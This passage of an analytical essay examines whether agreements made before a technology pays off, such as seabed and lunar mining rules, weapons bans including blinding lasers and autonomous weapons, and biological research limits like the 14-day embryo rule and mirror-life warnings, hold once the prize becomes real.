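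Metal prices were then lower than hoped, and the consortia lost interest. In 1994 governments rewrote Part XI, dropping the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology. Most of the industrial states that had stayed out then joined. The American government signed the revision, but the Senate never approved the convention. Having less to gain may have made compromise easier, but the states that expected to do the mining also got most of the changes they wanted.

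The ISA has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001. Seventeen of them cover 1.23 million square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. The ISA has never received an application for commercial mining, and its members have still not agreed on the rules for it. In 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, invoked a clause in the 1994 revision that gave the ISA two years to finish the rules. The deadline passed in 2023. Swissinfo's *Tiefseebergbau* reported that the 2026 annual session also ended without agreement.

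In April 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to speed up seabed mining in national and international waters. The Metals Company's new American subsidiary applied to NOAA soon afterwards. In January 2026, NOAA began to accept a single application for both exploration and commercial recovery. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), the company filed one the next day and enlarged its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Part of that area overlaps with areas covered by ISA contracts that the company's own subsidiaries hold through Nauru and Tonga.

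Other companies followed. Alberts and Alegría found that at least seven companies had filed about a dozen applications since April 2025. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the area that companies had requested or already held from the United States was about half as large as the area under ISA contract.

By mid-November 2026 nobody had started commercial deep-sea mining anywhere. NOAA had certified one exploration application from The Metals Company, meaning it found the company and its plans adequate, but certification does not grant a licence. Conservation groups sued over the certification in September (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expected NOAA to decide by mid-December whether to certify its larger application (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes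 for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). If NOAA certifies it, an environmental review and more public comments will follow.

Promoters now value the seabed metals in trillions of dollars. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) traces a $16 trillion figure in a stock promotion to a 2019 estimate for the metals in the whole region, but the application covers only part of that region. The figure also leaves out the cost of lifting the nodules, shipping them and separating the metals, so it reflects what people hope for better than what a mine would earn.

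The United States never accepted Part XI, so the American applications are not strictly a reversal. NOAA holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, while the ISA and the European Commission dispute that American law can authorise it there. But the rule was meant to cover the whole international seabed, and the United States, which refused it in 1982, is now putting pressure on it.

Opposition has also grown. Alberts and Alegría count 46 countries that want to hold back the industry, citing the risk to marine life, the need for more research and the lack of rules. Guam banned mining in its territorial waters in June 2026, but the ban does not cover federal waters farther out. This is roughly what Collingridge's dilemma would lead us to expect, because people can object to a harm more easily once they see it coming. The approach of mining has therefore made many states more willing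 to accept a stricter international rule, although one powerful state is now less willing to accept the existing one.

### The Moon

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits states from claiming the Moon as territory but does not expressly address whether anyone may own what they dig up there. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared the Moon's natural resources the common heritage of mankind. Its parties promised to set up an international system for exploiting them when "such exploitation is about to become feasible".

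That clause gives up most of the advantage of negotiating early. The drafters agreed on a principle before anyone knew who would gain, but they postponed dividing the gains until extraction is about to become feasible, when everyone will have a fair idea of which states and companies can do it.

Any profit was also remote. Astronauts had brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil at enormous expense, and nobody had a plausible plan for making money from more. Even so, the L5 Society, an American group of people who hoped to live and work in space, hired a lobbyist and campaigned against ratification, and the United States never signed. Edward Parson observed that the hoped-for benefits of a technology tend to be concrete and private, which fits this case, because the people who hoped to benefit organised before there was anything to mine.

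The agreement entered into force in 1984, after five countries had ratified it. France and India signed but did not ratify, and neither the Soviet Union nor China signed. Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024, leaving 17 parties. None of them has put a person into orbit with its own rocket.

Rival rules appeared when companies began to talk seriously about mining. A 2015 American statute gave citizens the right to own and sell any resources they obtain in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. In 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for exploring the Moon. The signatories hold that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory. More than fifty countries have now signed, including Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands, which are also parties to the Moon Agreement.

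Trade in lunar material has involved little money so far. In 2020 NASA offered four companies a total of $25,001 for small amounts of lunar soil, mainly to establish that people could buy and sell it. The states most likely to mine the Moon had rejected the common-heritage rule, and some had written a competing one, long before anyone could profit from mining.

### How the three prizes compare

| | The prize when states negotiated | The rule | What happened later |
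|---|---|---|---|
| **Antarctica** | Perhaps large oilfields, but none found and extraction far off | Mining banned in 1991 | No state has tried to mine |
| **Deep seabed** | Billions of dollars a year, possibly within a decade | International permission required | Softened in 1994; American applications outside the ISA from 2025 |
| **The Moon** | Unknown, with no date in sight | Common heritage, with the details left for later | Few parties; competing national laws from 2015 |

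A small or distant prize is not enough to produce restraint. If it were, the Moon Agreement should have been the most popular of the three, but it was the least popular. This may be because states, as in the two-state example, weigh the prize they expect against what restraint is worth to them. In Antarctica, governments wanted to protect a wilderness and preserve a treaty that had kept the peace there for thirty years. On the Moon there was little to protect, so even a slight hope of future profit could outweigh the benefit of a shared rule.

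The agreements also differ in how they restrain mining. The Madrid Protocol bans it in Antarctica for everyone, whereas the other two texts allow it and make the miners share the proceeds. A likely winner may object less to a ban that also binds its rivals than to a rule that makes it share the income from its own work. But three cases are too few to separate this explanation from the difference in value, and the Antarctic states had first agreed on a convention that allowed mining.

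None of the three cases shows a state keeping its word after learning that it had won a large prize, because nobody has yet mined any of these places at a profit. The seabed comes closest. From the two-state example, we would expect trouble there once the winner became known, but the United States had already refused the rule in 1982, when its companies had only good prospects. Agreement may therefore stop being easy once one state thinks it is ahead, which can be decades before anyone earns anything.

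## Bans on weapons before they were in use

Weapons are a harder test of early agreements than minerals that nobody has yet mined at a profit. Governments have several times outlawed a weapon that no army was using, and at least once the weapon later became very useful. The important facts in each case are what governments could build when they signed, what they expected to gain from the weapon, and what they did once it worked.

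### Bombs from balloons

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". Bombing from the air was already possible. Austrian forces had sent unmanned balloons carrying bombs against Venice in 1849, but did little damage because they could not steer the balloons. Armies used balloons mainly to watch the enemy.

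The delegates first favoured a permanent ban on attacks from balloons. William Crozier, an American army captain, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that the balloons of the day were too inaccurate to matter, but that a better aircraft might one day strike at the decisive point of a battle, and so shorten the war and save lives. The delegates therefore gave up an ineffective weapon for five years but kept the option of using a better one later.

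The declaration applied only to wars between states that had accepted it, and stopped applying if a state that had not accepted it joined the fighting. Britain did not sign. By the time its five-year term ended in 1905, Count Zeppelin had flown a steerable airship and the Wright brothers had flown an aeroplane.

A second Hague conference renewed the ban in 1907, to last until the end of a third conference that governments expected to hold in about eight years. This time Britain signed, as did the United States, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not. In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya, the first dropped from an aeroplane in war. This did not breach the declaration, since Italy had not signed it. A German airship bombed Liège in August 1914, and both sides were soon bombing from the air. The declaration did not apply to the several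 powers at war that had never accepted the renewal, or to anyone fighting them. The third conference never met, so the ban has technically never expired.

States gave up little by agreeing to the ban in 1899, as the claim about timing would predict, but the agreement did not last. Most of the major air powers had left it by 1907, before aircraft had won a battle, so the prospect of a useful weapon was enough to end their restraint.

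### How states came to ban blinding lasers

Campaigners for early bans more often cite a success from 1995, when states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people. The ban is Protocol IV of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add separate protocols on particular weapons. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, called it the first time in more than a century that states had banned a specific weapon before armies deployed it widely. She had attended the negotiations for Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the ban.

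The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light on the retina, so a laser at those wavelengths can destroy a person's sight in a fraction of a second. Binoculars make the injury worse because they gather more of the beam. The beam is silent and arrives at the speed of light, so the victim has no warning.

Sweden raised the danger of such weapons in the 1970s, during the talks that led to the CCW, but the convention did not mention them. In 1975 and 1976, Martin Marietta and Sanders Associates won U.S. military contracts to develop laser weapons for attack helicopters. Later projects developed lasers for vehicles, and then lasers that a soldier could carry. By 1995 the most advanced of the portable weapons was the U.S. Army's Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), and China's state arms company, Norinco, was advertising the ZM-87, a "portable laser disturber" with a peak output of fifteen megawatts.

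Sweden and Switzerland raised the matter again at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then held four meetings between 1989 and 1991 for officials, soldiers, lawyers and doctors. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum, draws on the reports of those meetings. The experts expected blinding lasers to spread, partly because they would be light and easy to transport. The ICRC later told governments that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. The report of the 1991 meeting estimated that rich countries would have such weapons to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most.

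Human Rights Watch believes this argument helped to convince armies that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. Suppose lasers benefit an army by 10 a year for the 20 years in which no enemy has them, and that afterwards enemy lasers harm it by 15 a year more than its own benefit it. Over 40 years the army gains 200 and loses 300, so it should prefer a ban, but an army that looks only 20 years ahead sees only the gain and refuses.

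The United States opposed any restriction until 1 September 1995, when the Pentagon renounced the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently and backed the negotiations. The CCW's first review conference opened in Vienna less than four weeks later. A spokesman said Defense Secretary William Perry felt strongly that the United States should take the lead. Public opinion may have helped, since the ICRC had been campaigning with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The Pentagon cancelled the LCMS that autumn. States adopted Protocol IV on 13 October 1995, and it entered into force in July 1998.

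### What Protocol IV allows

The protocol forbids armies to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if the weapons have other functions. It also forbids states to transfer them to anyone. A person counts as blind if they have irreversibly lost so much sight that, using both eyes, they cannot read at 20 feet what most people can read at 200.

Developing, making and storing these weapons remain legal, and so do several other uses of lasers:

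- **Rangefinders and target designators.** The rangefinder on the American M1 Abrams tank works at 1,064 nanometres, within the band that does the worst damage to the retina. It can blind someone, but that is not its purpose.
- **Dazzlers,** which overwhelm a person's sight for a short time.
- **Lasers aimed at optical equipment,** even if they blind somebody as a side effect.

States must take feasible precautions against blinding people with any of these lasers. The core rule also covers only the naked eye, with or without glasses. A weapon designed to blind only people looking through binoculars would arguably be lawful, although they are most at risk.

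Within three weeks, W. Hays Parks, a lawyer for the US Army, argued in a memorandum of 1 November 1995 that the parties had meant to prohibit only the mass blinding of soldiers, and that an army could therefore still blind individuals. Two members of Congress wrote to Perry about the memorandum, and in May 1996 he rejected its interpretation.

No army is known to have used a weapon that violates the protocol. Human Rights Watch says that nobody has ever produced one, but that is hard to reconcile with Norinco's advertising. By one often-repeated count, Norinco made about 22 ZM-87s before it stopped production in 2000. Dazzlers have become common. American soldiers used them at checkpoints in Iraq, and in 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding some of its crew.

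### Early, or of little use?

The ban on blinding lasers may have lasted because states adopted it early, or because the weapon had little military value. There is decent evidence that its value was low. A laser needs a clear line of sight, and a soldier who can see an enemy well enough to aim a laser can usually shoot him. The Pentagon cancelled one laser weapon for tanks and helicopters in 1983 and another for helicopters in 1986, long before the ban. Protocol IV also left armies free to use lasers for finding ranges, guiding bombs and disabling sensors, which were probably the uses they valued most.

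But people at the time saw some value in the weapon. American military studies described it as a highly effective force multiplier, the Pentagon funded it for two decades, and American diplomats resisted limits until almost the last moment. Armies seem to have expected a modest advantage from it, far less than they came to expect from aircraft.

The ban also came later than its reputation suggests, about twenty years after development began, when companies were ready to sell. Doctors and campaigners could warn about actual prototypes, so the harm was easier to foresee than in the early period that Collingridge described. But no army had yet trained large numbers of troops to use the weapon or built its tactics around it, so the Pentagon could drop the LCMS while losing little more than a contract. This stage may be the best time for a ban, though one success is weak evidence for that.

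Sean Watts, an American scholar of the law of war, compared many such cases in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), looking for features that help explain why states accept limits on some weapons and resist them on others. These include a weapon's effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether military medicine can treat the wounds, how much it disrupts the existing order, and its notoriety. Novelty and deployment are the features most closely tied to timing. By almost all of these measures, blinding lasers would have been easy to regulate, since they were of limited use, barely deployed and notorious, and they caused a wound that no surgeon could repair. Aircraft were just as new in 1907, but they were expected to be far more effective.

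It would help to know whether states also ban low-value weapons after using them. If they do, the early date of Protocol IV explains less about why states agreed to it.

### The weather, orbit and the sea floor

Weather modification is one example. From 1967 to 1972 the American military secretly seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam, hoping to lengthen the rainy season and turn North Vietnamese supply routes to mud. American intelligence estimated that rainfall rose by as much as 30 per cent in limited areas, but nobody could show that the seeding had caused the increase or had slowed the North Vietnamese much.

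Journalists exposed the operation, and in 1973 the US Senate called for a treaty. The convention on environmental modification, opened for signature in 1977, bans hostile changes to the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. Its supporters also had in mind artificial earthquakes and redirected hurricanes, which nobody could produce then or can now. The convention therefore banned some weapons before they existed and cloud seeding after it had been used with disappointing results, although small-scale cloud seeding may fall below its threshold. States accepted the convention without much difficulty, even though one had already used cloud seeding in a war. This suggests that the weapons' low value did more than early timing to make agreement possible.

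The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. Both superpowers could have put a bomb in orbit by then but had little reason to, because a missile on the ground could reach almost any target in about half an hour. A bomb in low orbit would pass near a given target only a few times a day and would be hard to repair. The treaty did not cover missiles that pass through space on their way to a target, or conventional weapons in orbit. From 1969 the Soviet Union deployed a missile that could send its warhead part of the way round the Earth. The American government accepted that this was legal, because the warhead would come down before completing an orbit.

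A nuclear weapon in orbit may be more useful today because armies rely on satellites, and one explosion could disable many of them. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing such a weapon. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. If the American account is right, Russia's program is the first serious challenge to the ban on such weapons since it was adopted more than half a century ago.

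The Seabed Arms Control Treaty of 1971, which bans nuclear weapons from the sea floor beyond 12 miles from the coast, has had no comparable test. Both superpowers already had submarines that could carry nuclear missiles, move and hide, and the treaty does not restrict them. A launcher fixed to the seabed would have been harder to maintain and, once found, easier to destroy. Nobody has shown that any state has broken the treaty, but states with missile submarines have had so little reason to break it that its long record is weak evidence of durability.

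### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are more valuable to armies than any of these. Once activated, they can select and attack targets without further human approval. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

CCW members took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and held their first expert meeting on them in 2014. In a 2015 memorandum, Human Rights Watch used Protocol IV as a model for a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, which it said did not yet exist but were years rather than decades away. States set up a formal group of experts at the CCW's fifth review conference in 2016. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the sixth conference, in December 2021, ended without progress after the United States, Japan and others blocked moves towards binding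 rules.

The expert group later received a mandate to draft elements of an agreement by the end of 2026. In August 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. A UN transcript records that the expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Reaching consensus required concessions. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement for a human to check AI-identified targets before a strike.

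The seventh review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating binding rules. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported that about 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Any of the 128 parties to the CCW can veto a decision.

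Løvold (2026) works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. He reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft contained no commitment to a treaty, only one to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the ​reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

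The states therefore agreed to spend two more years working out an instrument whose legal status is unsettled. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group may still recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said this was still possible, but states would again need consensus.

### Whether the early period is over

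Pope Leo XIV and humanitarian groups want governments to act before these weapons become too common to regulate easily. Brazil's delegate said that armies were already using them and that rules were late.

It is difficult to check how widely armies use autonomous weapons, because public information often does not show how much a human was involved in a particular attack. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) cites activists who say that some combatants have already deployed drones that can strike targets independently, though not yet on a wide scale. RBC-Ukraine reports that operators in Ukraine increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one. Manufacturers there expect reconnaissance drones to fly without operators but say that a human will still decide whether to strike.

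The answer also depends on what counts as autonomous. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, and Israel has long sold a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. The early period for such weapons had ended before the talks began, but it may not be quite over for weapons that search for people and select whom to kill by themselves.

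The war in Ukraine has made partial autonomy much more valuable. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, but software that steers the drone over the last stretch can let the attack succeed anyway. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that such software could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20 to 70–80 per cent. A human usually chooses the target first, so many of these drones would fall outside a ban on full autonomy. But an army with drones that can recognise and follow a target has less left to develop if it decides to let them choose targets without a human.

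The United States and its allies blocked progress in the talks in December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so later battlefield use does not explain why the talks failed. As with balloons in 1907, the states that expected to lead in the technology refused a limit before anyone had seen what the technology could do in a major war.

Using these technologies has not turned every user against a treaty either. RBC-Ukraine, relaying the Guardian's reporting, lists Ukraine and China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to. They may have risked little by doing so, because they could expect Russia or the United States to block it. China has also proposed a definition of unacceptable weapons so narrow that it might leave out most of what an army would want to build. Ukraine could perhaps accept a rule requiring human control over strikes if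 its own drones already complied with it. Still, Ukraine was apparently more open to a treaty than the United States, even though Ukraine was using these technologies to fight for its survival and the United States was not.

The veto cannot be the whole explanation, because Protocol IV passed under the same rule. In 1995 the United States changed its position on a weapon that offered a modest advantage, and negotiators could define that weapon by its purpose. Autonomy is much harder to isolate, because a software update could allow a drone that had needed its operator's approval to attack without it, and an inspector looking at the drone would see no difference.

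A narrower ban might still be possible. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Armies would give up less than under a complete ban and could keep their missile defences.

Some observers want to move the negotiations out of the CCW, to a forum where no state has a veto. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says that states can conclude a treaty in 15 months. Campaigners can point to the 1997 landmine ban, which governments negotiated outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and they would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too, as most of the leading air powers stayed out of the 1907 ban.

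## Limits on biological research that held until science reached them

Outsiders seldom know when an army could first have used a weapon that its government had given up. In biology the date is usually public, because scientists publish the experiment that first reaches a limit. Outsiders can therefore see how long people obeyed the limit while doing so required no sacrifice, and what they did once it required one.

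### The 14-day rule

In 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The next year an ethics board advising the American health department concluded that research on human embryos could be acceptable if nobody grew them in the laboratory for more than 14 days. An embryo in the womb has normally finished implanting by then. The department never acted on this advice, and the board lapsed in 1980.

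In Britain, a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the same 14-day limit in 1984. At about day 15 an embryo develops the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body. After that it rarely splits into twins, so the committee could treat the streak as the start of a single individual. Warnock also wanted a limit that inspectors could enforce, and said that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*).

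The 14-day rule protected scientists as well as restricting them. In 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 to advance a bill that would have outlawed most embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. In 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act set the limit at 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever came first. Researchers gained legal permission for their work in exchange for a limit that none of them could yet reach. Embryos in the laboratory rarely survived much more than a week, and IBTimes UK's *UK Scientists Advocate for Comprehensive Review of 14-Day Rule on Embryo Research* calls the limit "largely theoretical" at that time.

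In 2016 two teams, at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York, reported growing human embryos for 12 to 13 days. They had found conditions in which an embryo could attach to a dish and keep developing without tissue from a mother. Both teams ended their experiments because of the 14-day rule. In 2019 other researchers kept monkey embryos alive for about 20 days, which suggested that human embryos might survive that long.

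For 26 years the 14-day rule barely restricted researchers, but it now limits their work. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, reports that laboratories now destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it, and no longer because they lack the technique to continue. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that wants a longer limit, says the rule also discourages researchers from projects that even approach day 14.

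### A guideline changed, but the laws did not

The International Society for Stem Cell Research publishes guidelines that many laboratories and journals follow. Until 2021, these prohibited growing human embryos past day 14. That year the society removed the prohibition without setting a new limit, and called for a public debate. It said a specialised committee could consider each proposal for a longer experiment where the public broadly supported such work and local law allowed it.

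The society could change its rule without asking a legislature, and its members include the people who would carry out the research. It did so five years after the rule began to restrict their work. The change did not affect the limit in countries where it is law. The United States has no federal law setting a 14-day limit, although Congress has refused since 1996 to fund research that destroys embryos, and some states have stricter laws. A privately funded American laboratory may therefore have more freedom than a British one.

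Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), also recommends extending the limit to 28 days. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced the recommendation in 2024, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In his speech, *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, he said that a scientific possibility was not enough reason to change the law, but did require people to ask whether it should change.

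Parliament has not yet changed the 14-day limit. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked for a power to extend it through secondary legislation (Westminster Brief's *Fertility Treatment Regulation*). In July a minister said the government was considering reforms to fertility regulation (Westminster Brief's *IVF Treatment*). In early December, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* still described 14 days as the British limit.

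The Netherlands provides a more direct test because its parliament has just changed part of its embryo law. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research (Darroch, 2026, *Senators back plan to cultivate embryos for scientific research*). Scientists had been limited to embryos left over from IVF, which were too old for studying the first hours after fertilisation. But the new law keeps the 14-day limit (Infobae, 2026, *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos*), even though in 2023 the Dutch Health Council had recommended 28 days. The law will take effect once a royal decree sets a date.

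The Dutch vote suggests that the limit can survive when legislators relax other rules, though the sponsors had a majority of only three and may have avoided anything that would cost them votes. The British delay is weaker evidence, because Parliament last revised its Act thoroughly in 2008 and may not have found time to do so again. Once a limit is law, changing it requires a majority, so the bias towards the status quo that can defeat a proposed ban also protects an existing one.

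The temptation to exceed the limit has also been modest so far. Scientists hope that studying older embryos would help them understand miscarriage and congenital disorders, but no patient would lose an existing treatment if the limit stayed, and no company has a product that depends on changing it.

Researchers can also grow models of early embryos from stem cells. These partly substitute for embryos, and the British limit does not cover them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that a legal interpretation treating such models as embryos has effectively halted this research in Australia. Where scientists can use the models, they may have less reason to press for a longer limit on embryos, so the ten years since 2016 are a fairly weak test of the limit.

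### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, showed that bacteria could take up such DNA and copy it as they multiplied. By then the biochemist Paul Berg had postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, and colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

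In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into bacteria. No laboratory is known to have broken the pause. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that depended on the risk.

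Unlike the 14-day rule, the pause constrained research from its first day, because researchers could already do the experiments. But it lasted only seven months and mainly delayed their work. Industry lost almost nothing, since no company yet depended on the technique.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar proposals into detailed guidelines. These required better-sealed laboratories and weakened strains of bacteria for riskier experiments. They also banned some work, such as releasing engineered organisms into the environment, and generally limited cultures to 10 litres, far too little for a factory. The guidelines were compulsory only for federally funded laboratories, but most companies said they would comply.

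The NIH began to loosen the guidelines within about a year.

| | Rules | Evidence on risk | Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1974** | Letter asks for a pause | Mostly conjecture | Stanford applies for a patent on the technique |
| **1975** | Asilomar meeting | | |
| **1976** | NIH guidelines | | Boyer and an investor found Genentech |
| **1977** | NIH proposes looser rules in September | Experts judge the usual laboratory strain unlikely to cause an epidemic | Genentech gets bacteria to make a human hormone |
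| **1978** | NIH adopts looser rules in December | | Genentech makes human insulin and signs a contract with Eli Lilly |
| **1979** | | Tests of virus DNA in mice | |
| **1980** | NIH relaxes most work with the usual strain further | | Genentech sells shares to the public in October |
| **1982** | NIH replaces the remaining prohibitions with case-by-case review in April | | American regulators approve the insulin in October |

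### Whether evidence or money loosened the guidelines

Scientists did learn a good deal about the risk. Most experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had kept since the 1920s and that survives poorly in the human gut. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, infectious disease specialists concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to make K-12 cause epidemics. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss, who had earlier urged great caution, had come to a similar view after working for years on a weakened version of the strain.

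Researchers also discovered in 1977 that many animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot edit out, so a random piece of animal DNA was less likely to do anything in a bacterium. In 1979 NIH scientists published a direct test of the original fear. They had put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into K-12 and given the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

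The historian Susan Wright gives more weight to money and competition. In *Molecular Politics* (1994) she argues that scientists and officials read ambiguous evidence in ways that suited a field with growing commercial prospects. The NIH proposed looser rules about eighteen months before the polyoma results appeared. The Falmouth conclusion was also narrow, since a strain that cannot start an epidemic might still harm the person handling it.

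The prospect of a reward affected how people worked. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later said it had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Genentech made its human insulin genes chemically instead of taking them from human cells, partly because the guidelines were less strict about synthetic DNA.

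But nobody was selling a medicine made with recombinant DNA until after the NIH relaxed its guidelines in April 1982. Genentech went public nearly two years after the NIH first loosened them, and its shares rose from $35 to as much as $88 on the first day. If money caused the first changes, it was money that people expected to earn. Scientists had another motive. They were already getting results and publications from the technique, and the guidelines were delaying more of them.

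Evidence and money could also have lifted a limit together when neither would have done so alone. Suppose officials keep a precaution as long as the harm they expect it to prevent exceeds the benefit it delays. At first they put the harm at 50 and the benefit at 10. New evidence lowers the expected harm to 20, and commercial prospects raise the benefit to 30. The new evidence alone would not end the precaution, since 20 is more than 10, and neither would the new prospects alone, since 50 is more than 30. With both, officials drop it because the benefit of 30 exceeds the harm of 20.

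If evidence was the main reason the NIH relaxed its rules, the rules should have loosened most for the organisms that researchers had studied. They did loosen early and substantially for the E. coli strain K-12, but companies used K-12 too, so the same thing should have happened if money was the main reason.

The ban on releasing engineered organisms is more informative, because tests on K-12, a feeble laboratory strain, could not show how a hardier microbe would fare in a field. The NIH replaced the ban with case-by-case review, which relaxed the rule further than those tests could justify. But in 1982 its advisers rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary.

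New evidence probably explains most of the relaxation of limits on ordinary laboratory work, while expected benefits help to explain its speed and some of its breadth. Nobody has traced an epidemic to this kind of work in the half century since Asilomar, which suggests that the original fears were greater than the risk warranted, but does not show that officials in 1978 had enough evidence to know that.

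### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would do the reverse. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made mirror proteins and mirror DNA.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium. Immune systems, and the viruses that attack bacteria, recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might fail to stop it. If one escaped from a laboratory, it could infect people, animals and plants and spread unchecked. It would have a handicap, however, because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

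Some of the people who signed the warning had wanted to build mirror cells. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, recalled that 80 or 90 specialists discussed the idea at a US National Science Foundation workshop in 2018 and "not one of us thought this was a bad idea" (quoted by DeMarco in *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*). In 2019 the foundation awarded a $3 million grant for work towards mirror cells. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the warning's authors included recipients of the grant, two Nobel laureates, and the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, who had both hoped to help create mirror life.

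The signatories expected mirror bacteria to have real benefits. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, so drugs made from them could last longer, and mirror bacteria could produce such drugs in large quantities. But the signatories proposed giving up only the organisms, including any with built-in safeguards against escape. Chemists could still make mirror molecules without living cells, though perhaps at greater cost. Glass also said that many of the advances needed for mirror cells would help people build non-mirror synthetic cells, so much of the signatories' research could continue.

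The payoff was also distant. DeMarco cites an estimate that scientists could create mirror microbes in ten to 30 years with about half a billion dollars. This makes restraint easier because the benefits are too far off for anyone to depend on them, and a project of that size cannot go ahead without funding. The warning therefore called for funders to make clear that they would not support work to create mirror organisms. If the cost fell to a few million dollars, a refusal by the large funders would achieve much less.

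Several organisations have since taken up the warning. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that mirror cells might evade natural barriers, and in July the research institute RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone from creating mirror life. Specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss the risks. The Straits Times reported proposals for global rules and for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. These recommendations have no legal force, so for now restraint depends mainly on scientists and funders.

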